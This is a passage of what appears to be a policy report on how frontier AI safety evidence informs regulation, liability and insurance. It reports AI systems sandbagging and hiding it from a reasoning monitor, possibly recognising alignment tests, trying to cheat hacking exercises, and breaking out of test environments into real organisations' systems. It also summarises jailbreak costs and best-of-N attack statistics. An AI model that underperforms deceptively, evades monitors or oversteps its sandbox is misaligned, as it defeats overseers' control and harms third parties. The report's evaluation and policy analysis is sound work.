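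That chapter comes closest to setting a standard for the risk itself. Developers that sign it must set their own limit on risk, justify it, and hold back any model that exceeds it. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable levels", and to record why it considers the risk acceptable and what would undermine that judgment. A regulator can check such a record for gaps and contradictions, but has no official failure rate to compare it with.

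California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, with the results, for each new frontier model. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time and adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises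 the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

A developer that must follow its own policy can comply most easily if the policy is vague. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that scores above 50% on a named test, and another promises to make a holistic judgment. If each releases a model that scores 60%, only the first developer has broken its promise.

A regulator may enforce a different policy from the one that governs a model's release. OpenAI presents its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as its framework under California law. The two overlap, but the Frontier Governance Framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it classifies any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe. Anthropic likewise handles legal definitions in separate compliance documents. A regulator reading a system card (the developer's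 report on a new model's tests and safeguards) has to check which policy's thresholds the developer applied.

### Astra and biology

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests for the High threshold in biology. The tests are based on the hypothesis that a novice's main obstacle is a lack of practical laboratory skills, especially skills that people rarely write down.

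| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% (80th-percentile expert) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols, 108 questions | 54% (80th-percentile expert) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, 60 questions | 80% (experts' most common answers) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

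OpenAI counted three of the four results as above the threshold. As a precaution, it treated Astra as High, and said that laboratory studies with people might eventually change that conclusion. Astra fell short on all four further tests, which cover biological design and bear on the Critical threshold. OpenAI therefore released the model and kept the safeguards it requires at High, including trained refusals, automatic blocks and account bans.

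The third row shows how much can depend on scoring. A score of 63.3% on 60 questions is 38 right answers. The adjusted score of 90% also counts 16 refusals as right, which leaves 6 wrong answers. Astra is below the threshold if refusals count as failures and above it if they count as successes. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Each choice is defensible for some purpose. A developer worried about users who get past the refusals should assume that the model could have answered the refused questions correctly. An insurer covering ordinary use might reasonably prefer the unadjusted score, because ordinary users get no answer when the model refuses.

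The thresholds involve judgment too. On the virology test, Astra outscored roughly four in five experts, whose average was 22.1%. But the High threshold concerns how much help a novice gets, and a model could know more than the experts and still be unable to guide a novice through practical work. For the design tests, OpenAI writes that a threshold is hard to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

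### Whether people do better with a model

Uplift studies measure help more directly by comparing people working with and without a model. Anthropic ran one before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) reports that participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had only the internet, and another also had the model with its safeguards removed. Graders gave the internet group an average of 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, though the groups were small. Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for stronger protections, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. It released the model with those protections, including filters on dangerous biological requests and tighter security against theft.

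Someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Their tasks together represented part of the work of producing a virus. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the group with models and 6.6% of the group without them, a difference well within chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as likely with models, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

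The laboratory trial should carry more weight in deciding whether a model meets the High threshold, because it measured what novices managed to do. The models may still have helped, since the interval includes a gain of more than double. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and the participants' prompting skill may have limited them as much as the models did. A developer that fears a catastrophe can reasonably remain cautious after this result.

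A court would have more trouble using this trial. With a relative risk of 1.4, the formula for the probability of causation, (*RR* − 1)/*RR*, gives 29%, and the interval runs from zero to 62%, so the trial doesn't establish whether the probability meets the civil standard of more than 50%. The formula shouldn't be applied to the ratio of 2.5 from Anthropic's trial, which would give 60%, because that ratio compares marks for written plans and the formula needs the rates at which something actually happened.

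### Astra and hacking

In its other decision about Astra, OpenAI at first could not rule out a danger and later believed one was present. For cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

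OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI stopped any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports that the company's monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI was already tightening its controls after AI agents running a hacking test broke into another company's systems.

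By September 1 the wording had changed, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that Astra meets the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The testers suspected that some of these flaws were in Astra's training data, so they built a version from 20 flaws that became public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate assessment, experts had Astra attack a widely used browser without their advice. According to OpenAI, Astra broke in after 29 hours, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. After 12 more hours, Astra had adapted the attack to the official release.

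The case for rating Astra Critical is strong but not complete. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, against 34 for Sol. But it observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges. Someone who reads "many hardened real-world critical systems" strictly could argue that Astra fell short. OpenAI gave more weight to its own experts' results, and was probably right to, given the consequences of rating Astra too high or too low. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI had breached a duty, or a jury deciding what Astra could do, would have to consider Irregular's negative results seriously.

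The decision to release Astra then depended on its safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. The company also limited access to the most advanced functions, applied stricter rules to suspicious accounts, and added a monitor that can halt the model mid-task. It concluded that these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The capability part of the decision has a written definition and dozens of scores, but the public documents give no comparable number for "sufficiently". Outsiders can therefore check that the safeguards exist, but not how much risk remains.

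### Saturated tests and weak elicitation

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish them. OpenAI believes two of the three biology tests on which Astra passed the threshold may be saturated, and is considering retiring them. It has already retired the two hacking tests it used for the High threshold. A saturated test can still confirm that a model has a basic skill, but a regulator cannot use it to tell whether the newest model is more dangerous than the last. Retiring a test also ends the series of results an insurer would need to see a trend.

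Sometimes a score comes from a flaw in the test. In a test that OpenAI retired with Astra's release, the model had to pick out the proteins that bind to a target, and the instructions did not mention that each set of five contained exactly one. Some trial versions of the model worked this out from the name of a software setting, which included "single_true". The testers found the leak by reading transcripts and could not have found it from the scores. The final scores are also odd, since Sol scored 7.6% and Astra scored 0.0%, although Astra is otherwise the stronger model.

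*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks can both overstate and understate ability. They can overstate it because any task specified precisely enough to grade can also be used to train a model. In one of the paper's examples, a model that always guesses will score better on a multiple-choice medical test than one that admits when it doesn't know, but it will be worse at helping a clinician. Benchmarks can understate ability because an agent may fail at a login puzzle or usage limit that a person could clear in seconds.

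Kapoor and colleagues propose testing what a system can do at its best with a few long, realistic tasks, in which people may help with incidental obstacles and then study the logs closely. In their trial, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable intervention. The run cost about $1,000, with only $25 spent on developing the app and most of the rest on checking whether Apple had approved it. A single success is good evidence that an agent can do the task, which is what a developer needs to know, but it doesn't give an insurer a success rate.

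Strong elicitation takes a lot of resources, and outside testers usually have less time for it than attackers do. The UK AI Security Institute tested features of Astra that might help it evade monitoring, but OpenAI reports that the institute could not complete tests of the model as an agent. A negative result from a short outside test may be due more to the test's length than to the model's abilities.

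### Models that expect a test

When the same institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, UK AI Security Institute, December 2026). Such an evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for instance by giving it an opportunity to break a rule.

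Testers cannot conclude from the 96% figure that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. They would have to compare its behavior with and without the suspicion, and at this rate only 40 of 1,000 runs would lack it. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 40, the upper bound on its failure rate in such runs would still be about 7%, and the model may have suspected a test in some of them without mentioning it.

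Interpreting the 96% figure also requires knowing how often the model identifies real tasks as possible tests. If that rate is also 96%, the model cannot tell the two apart, and its good behavior in tests may well carry over to real work. If the rate is only 2%, the tests mostly measured behavior under a condition that customers will hardly ever encounter. Anyone who wants to rely on an alignment test should ask for both rates.

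A model that recognizes it is being tested might also deliberately do badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

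This shows that Astra can hide poor performance on request, not that it has done so unprompted. The risk hardly matters for the hacking decision, since a model cannot fake a working attack on a browser. It matters much more when a developer uses a low score to rule out a capability, as OpenAI did with the biological design tests. For those tests, the company reported whichever result was better, Astra's or that of a version trained not to refuse. That deals with refusals, but either version could still underperform on purpose.

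Some of Astra's best safety results raise the same difficulty. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Better training may well explain the change, but so might a better ability to recognize traps. OpenAI later added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. It also ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Because those tasks come from everyday work, this smaller improvement is probably a better guide to what a customer would see than the drop from 56% to zero.

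### What outsiders can take from "could not rule out"

When a developer says it could not rule out a danger, it reports a decision as well as a fact about the model. If the developer acts at a 1% probability of danger, as in the earlier example, readers learn only that it put the probability at 1% or higher. Developers gave much the same description of Opus 4 in May 2025 and Astra in early August 2026. Within a month, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did pose the danger, while the later laboratory trial gave some reason to doubt that models of Opus 4's generation did.

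Such a statement is most useful to a regulator. Where the law requires a developer to follow its own policy, the statement establishes the date from which the policy's stronger safeguards applied. The regulator can then check whether the developer put them in place without settling how dangerous the model is. The absence of a statement is harder to interpret, because the developer may have ruled the danger out with good tests or tested too weakly to detect it.

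The statement gives an insurer neither a frequency nor a cost. It also concerns the wrong losses for most policies, since Astra's skill at attacking browsers has no bearing on how often a pharmacy's chatbot gives a wrong dose. It is more relevant to companies that insure businesses against cyberattacks, because a model that makes attacks easier could increase claims from many policyholders at once, including those that have never used it. Even for these insurers, the label is less useful than some of the measurements behind it. Irregular estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, which gives an underwriter some idea of how many more attackers could afford to try.

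A jury could easily misread the phrase as an admission, but a developer could truthfully use it when the probability is only 2%, far below the civil standard of proof. The statement is much better evidence that the developer knew of the possibility, which can matter when a jury decides whether the developer took reasonable care. It may even help the developer's defense if strong safeguards followed promptly.

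If juries treated precautions as an admission of danger, developers would have a reason to make their warning thresholds less sensitive or to describe their doubts less frankly. Laws that require developers to publish their risk assessments limit how much they can withhold, but do little to stop them from avoiding the tests most likely to leave them in doubt.

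## Adversarial tests and what their results mean

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is a search for inputs or conditions that make a system fail. A tester who gets a model to give forbidden help has proved that the failure exists, and usually knows roughly how much work it took to find. The tester still does not know how often it happens in ordinary use, because the tester chose cases likely to cause failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction. Jones and colleagues add that an adversarial search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others if testers look in the wrong place.

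### One failure, two numbers

Suppose a safeguard gives way in 0.1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A developer worried about a determined attacker needs to know the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, calculated for as many attempts as the attacker can make. At 5,000 attempts that chance is 99.3%, so the safeguard offers little protection against someone who can automate the requests.

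An insurer needs the 0.1% failure rate and the number of attempts its customers will face. If the pharmacy chain handles 50,000 chats a year and one in 10,000 is hostile, it can expect five attempts a year and one failure every 200 years. A fault that is urgent for the developer can therefore have almost no effect on the chain's premium.

A regulator enforcing a duty to test can read the 63% as the chance that a test of 1,000 attempts would have exposed the fault. A developer that ran such a test honestly still had a 37% chance of missing it. In court, if the developer could have afforded 5,000 attempts, the plaintiff can argue that a careful developer would have found the fault, but would still need other evidence that the fault caused the injury.

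In June 2026, research on a single possible jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) led the US Commerce Department to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone. It objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify a recall and told officials that other models could do the same thing, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the controls on the company's response to the problem. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards.

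A single success can justify a step like this, however low the success rate, if that success could lead to a catastrophe. But if Anthropic was right about the other models, restricting two models removed little of the danger. The government would have needed results from the same test on competing models to settle that.

### From attempts to estimates

The 63% assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. In practice, a model may refuse some harmful requests almost every time and often answer others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for these differences. Let *S*ₙ be the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in *n* attempts. Their forecast for a larger number of attempts, *N*, is

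*S*_N ≈ 1 − (1 − *S*ₙ)(*n*/*N*)^α,

where α is small if many requests almost never succeed. If 40% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 76% should succeed within 1,000. If every request were equally likely to succeed, the figure would be 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to forecast the result of 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one type of attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. A developer that tries each attack once may therefore fix the less serious weakness. The value of α holds only for the attacks, model, requests and scoring method used in the test.

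Repeating a request, even without a jailbreak, can reveal harmful answers that a single try misses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

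That experiment took more than three million answers per model, so the team also tried importance sampling, which requires fewer. They drew answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and the original was 1,000 times less likely to produce each of those 50. The estimated rate for the original is (50/500)/1,000, or 0.01%. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about this size from 500 answers, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with ordinary repetition.

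Yang and colleagues extended importance sampling to events as rare as one in a billion, but only on small models and mostly harmless events whose true probabilities they could check. For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. This margin is wider than the factor of ten that makes Jones and colleagues' forecasts hard for an insurer to use.

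Both importance-sampling methods estimate the failure rate for a given prompt. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change that rate by several orders of magnitude, so an insurer would still need to know what customers type. Angell's team can forecast the risk on new prompts, but only if those prompts resemble the ones tested. Both methods also require access to the model's internals, so for a closed model, an insurer or a plaintiff's expert would need the developer's cooperation.

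Forecasts can also help a developer decide where to search. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between two AI models for writing attacks, one cheap and one better but more expensive. Using the forecasts, they picked the more productive model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the one that won more often. When the two differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Their method does not account for attackers who change tactics after seeing how the target model responds.

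### Measuring the effort

Some testers report how long it took to break a model instead of how often their attempts succeeded. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. The institute's red team, which Davies leads, later took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

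The time one search takes is a very noisy measurement. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour and succeeds after seven hours, the 95% interval for the true average runs from about 2 hours to 276. If two equally secure models are each searched once, there is a 50% chance that one search will take at least three times as long as the other. The chance of a 40-fold gap is only about 5%, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the institute's result. These calculations are rough because experts learn as they go.

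FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. The nonprofit ran the same automated attacks on four models. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find universal jailbreaks in every field tested. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000. These figures are for an attacker with FAR.AI's tools and little skill. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

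A developer can compare such costs with what different attackers could spend. An insurer cannot use them to estimate how often attacks will succeed without knowing how many people will try. It also has to consider that if the first attacker publishes a reusable jailbreak, others can copy it without paying the full cost, which may cause correlated losses.

In a bounty program, a company pays outsiders who report faults. If nobody claims a $10,000 prize for a year, any faults may be very hard to find, or nobody may have looked. A company that counts only successful reports cannot tell which, because it doesn't know how much time the other participants spent. It would have to register participants and log their attempts to measure their effort. People may also have found faults and not reported them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues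 that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies.

### The incentive not to search

A thorough search helps a developer fix faults, but it also leaves a record of the ones it could not fix. Let *L* be the expected cost of lawsuits over a fault the developer never looked for, *K* the cost if it found the fault and left it in place, and *u* the share of discovered faults that it can't fix. Ignoring the cost of the search itself, looking reduces the developer's legal costs only if

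*uK* < *L*.

Suppose an undiscovered fault would cost a developer $5 million in court, and a known but unfixed one $15 million. The developer gains from searching only if it can fix more than two thirds of the faults it finds. If it can fix half, searching makes the public safer but raises the developer's expected legal bill. This worry is realistic for language models, because safety training often makes a failure rarer without eliminating it.

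Reporting laws can make the problem worse. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that a company has a reason to do a risk assessment badly or skip it if the assessment triggers a duty to report and the law sets no minimum standard for it. They recommend minimum standards and would let companies combine and anonymize some reports.

The main reply is that failing to search can be negligent. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, negligence means failing to take reasonable measures to prevent harm, and a plaintiff can argue that those measures include looking for faults. If courts accept this, *L* rises towards *K*. Once the two are equal, the developer benefits from searching if it can fix any of the faults it finds.

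How much a developer can reasonably be expected to search for weaknesses depends partly on what the search costs. A developer whose model can be broken for $58 would have trouble arguing that the search was too expensive, particularly since FAR.AI reports that defenses already exist for every type of weakness it found. The developer would have a much stronger case if finding the fault took months of expert work.

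The Tech Policy Press article goes further and proposes treating advanced AI as an "ultrahazardous" activity, which generally means a company has to pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. What the company knew would then matter much less, so searching for faults would be much less of a legal disadvantage. The company would also have to pay for harm from some faults that no reasonable search could have found.

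A record can help the developer too. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) advise companies that test with reduced safeguards to document the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved the decision. They think such a record can be an effective defense against a charge of recklessness. A company that tries to protect its findings by privilege would have difficulty using them to show that it took care.

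### When the test causes the harm

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their security tests had affected uninvolved organizations. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, during an internal hacking test with reduced safeguards. The models were looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16, before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

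The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, the earliest from April, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Four of those six runs affected the same organization, where the models reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. The tests ran in an environment operated by Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had realized that the environment was connected to the internet.

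Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This should not be used as the rate for customers, because these were hacking tests without the usual safeguards, which Anthropic believes would have blocked the behavior. Spot checks can easily miss a failure this rare. Reviewers reading a random 1% of the transcripts would have had only a 6% chance of seeing any of the six runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts.

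Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything, so they might never have known whom to sue if Anthropic had not looked. Anthropic searched and published its findings despite this incentive problem.

It is unclear whether either company had to report. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", although only California's law was in force at the time. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behavior. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face incident meets all these conditions. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, but not an attack on a real company. Even where the law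 applies, a report needs to include little more than the date of the incident and a brief summary.

Liability is equally unsettled. Cohen and colleagues argue that prosecutors or victims could rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. One provision applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. Turning off a capable model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to outside networks could well be reckless. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. A plaintiff or prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional, and both developers meant to keep their models inside the test.

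Cohen and colleagues cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program damaged computers without further direction from him. He had built the program to spread, though, which weakens the case as a precedent. No court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in UK law too, over whether recklessly or negligently releasing such a system should be an offense.

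A negligence claim would avoid the question of intent, and the developers' own accounts would matter a great deal. Anthropic wrote that checking the internet connections and monitoring runs in real time could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. An article in Lawfare notes that OpenAI's first disclosure described neither negligence nor a misconfigured test environment. That may have been accurate, since OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. But OpenAI later reported that an internal team had seen unauthorized internet access in late May. A plaintiff could use that report to argue that the company had warning.

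Insurance may not cover the next incident of this kind. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) reports that Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, is considering exclusions for AI agents.

After the incident, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some training, and cooperated with an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations. In September, it postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns about unauthorized behavior (Ortutay, 2026, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*). Anthropic paused its hacking tests and resumed them under stricter rules. When outside organizations test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to isolate the test environment by default, check it for ways out before they begin, and monitor every run in real time.

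These conditions are hard to meet, even for experts. During the AI Security Institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had used real outside accounts and services without permission. Few insurers or plaintiffs' experts could run such tests safely, so most will have to rely on records of tests that someone else designed.

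## Incidents, claims and the pricing of AI insurance

An insurer that works from someone else's test records still has to set a price, with few past claims to check it against. The records provide only some of the information needed to calculate that price.

### From evidence to a premium

Trout and colleagues sketch the calculation in one formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin).

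Exposure is the amount of use, probability is the chance of a claim per unit of use, and severity is the average cost of a claim. Their product is the expected loss. The next two factors adjust it for the customer's safeguards and line of business, and the last is an extra charge for correlated losses.

Take the pharmacy chain again, with its 50,000 chats a year. If one chat in 10,000 leads to a claim and the average claim costs $2,000, the expected loss is $10,000. Suppose the underwriter sets the system factor at 0.9 because the safeguards are good, the sector factor at 1.5 because the business is health care, and the accumulation factor at 1.3, and wants a margin of 10%. The premium is

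(10,000 × 0.9 × 1.5 × 1.3) / 0.9 = $19,500.

Almost half of the premium comes from figures that the underwriter sets largely by judgment. An error in any term of the calculation also directly changes the price. If one chat in 1,000 leads to a claim, the premium should be $195,000.

The terms of the policy determine how much of this the insurer has to know. An average claim of $2,000 could mean that 99 claims in 100 cost $1,000 and the other costs $101,000. If the policy pays at most $25,000 per claim, the insurer's average cost falls to $1,240. The insurer then pays the same whether the worst claim costs $101,000 or $10 million, and the pharmacy chain bears the rest. Low limits let an insurer sell cover on poor evidence because the customer keeps the part of the risk that nobody has measured. An exclusion has the same effect, leaving the customer with all the losses from a particular cause.

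### What a release test adds

| Part of the price | What a developer's release test can offer | What the insurer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Nothing | The customer's volume of use |
| Probability | A failure rate on the developer's test cases | A failure rate for the customer's system, and the share of failures that lead to claims |
| Severity | Examples of the worst things the model did under attack | What those things would cost this customer |
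| System and sector | The model's own safeguards | What the customer lets the system do, and for whom |
| Accumulation | Nothing about failures that customers share | How many customers use the same model, and how often they fail together |

The second row includes a step from wrong answers to claims. If the chain's chatbot gives a wrong answer in one chat in 100, and one chat in 10,000 leads to a claim, then one wrong answer in 100 produces a claim. A test can measure how often the chatbot is wrong, but an insurer learns from claims whether customers act on wrong answers, get hurt and complain. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) therefore treats developers' evaluations as evidence about how losses could arise, not as loss experience.

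Trout and colleagues also want to use red teaming to set an upper limit on severity. They reason that a system that won't leak customer data under sustained attack has a much smaller worst case. It is safer to treat the results as a lower limit. A tester who gets an agent to send money to a stranger has shown that losses can be at least that bad, but a failed attempt doesn't rule out such losses.

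What the customer allows the system to do may matter more than which model the system runs on. Zhu makes autonomy a primary rating variable, on a scale from assistants that only draft text, through agents that carry out transactions, to systems that control physical equipment. A release test cannot determine where a customer falls on that scale.

In a June 2026 report prompted by Anthropic's decision to release its Mythos model only to vetted partners, Gallagher Re complained that current evaluations were not designed for underwriting and neglect behavior in real operation. The broker raises four other objections, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without improving reliability. Narrow tests may push models to behave alike,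 and current methods do not measure whether those models would fail together. The range of possible inputs is also effectively infinite.

The last complaint is the weakest, because a random sample of real traffic can estimate a failure rate no matter how many inputs are possible. The others are harder to answer. Gallagher Re notes that leading models score around 95% or more on several common benchmarks, so an underwriter has little basis for charging one customer more than another.

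Some newer tests may be more useful. Gallagher Re points to the Omniscience Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which scores how often models make things up as well as how often they are right. Suppose two models each know the answers to 80% of a customer's questions, but one guesses on 60% of the rest and the other on 5%. If every guess is wrong, the first model gets 12% of all the questions wrong and the second gets 1% wrong. An insurer could use a difference that large if the test results held for the customer's own questions.

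Testing every customer's system would be expensive. Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index cost just under $5,000 to run on one model, according to Risk & Insurance, while the margin on the pharmacy chain's policy is $1,950. Insurers can spread the cost of testing a model over everyone who uses it, but they have to justify the cost of testing one customer's deployment on that customer's policy alone.

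Gallagher Re also worries about access. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes the broker's Ed Pocock on the risk of "defaulting to scale and brand as proxies for safety". Insurers would then favor the biggest developers and make correlated losses worse. This is a good argument for independent testing in general, but for restricted models it applies mainly to insurers that cover cyberattacks, because a business such as a pharmacy isn't allowed to deploy those models.

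### Incident and claims data

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the report by Trout and colleagues, proposes an eight-part plan to build the missing evidence: shared incident data, catastrophe models, standards, consistent policy wording, technical checks on applicants, pricing, monitoring during the policy, and claims handling whose lessons inform the other parts. The parts depend on one another, so the industry would have to start several at once.

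The lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance and maintains a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. This is a reason to check the company's figures, though not to dismiss the plan. The company estimates that the United States could forgo some $200 billion in output over ten years if insurers do not play their part. To get this figure, it lowered a country-readiness score by 0.06 in one scenario, raised it by 0.02 in another, and scaled an International Monetary Fund forecast to match. The size of the estimate therefore depends on changes the company chose.

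The company's analysis of incidents is more informative. From 2023 to 2025, its index of AI incidents doubled each year while its index of usage grew 4.5-fold. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell over the two years to

(2/4.5)² ≈ 20%

of their starting level. But the number of incidents still quadrupled. An insurer that had charged a fixed group of customers by headcount would have faced about four times as many incidents for the same income, which is why Trout and colleagues want premiums to follow usage. They warn that the data are noisy and combine very different kinds of incident.

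They also think the worst losses are growing. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false statements in AI search results that allegedly cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and families were bringing wrongful-death suits against AI companies. The trend may be real, but these cases are weak evidence for it, because the largest of 400 incidents will usually be worse than the largest of 100 even if incidents in general have not become more severe.

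Counts of lawsuits have a similar weakness. The Royal Gazette reports Gallagher Re's estimate that US litigation over generative AI grew 978% from 2021 to 2025, but 2021 was before ChatGPT, when there was little to sue over. Many cases also settle out of court, and public incident databases rarely record what an incident cost. For now, underwriters often have to base severity estimates on similar human mistakes, such as a data breach or bad financial advice.

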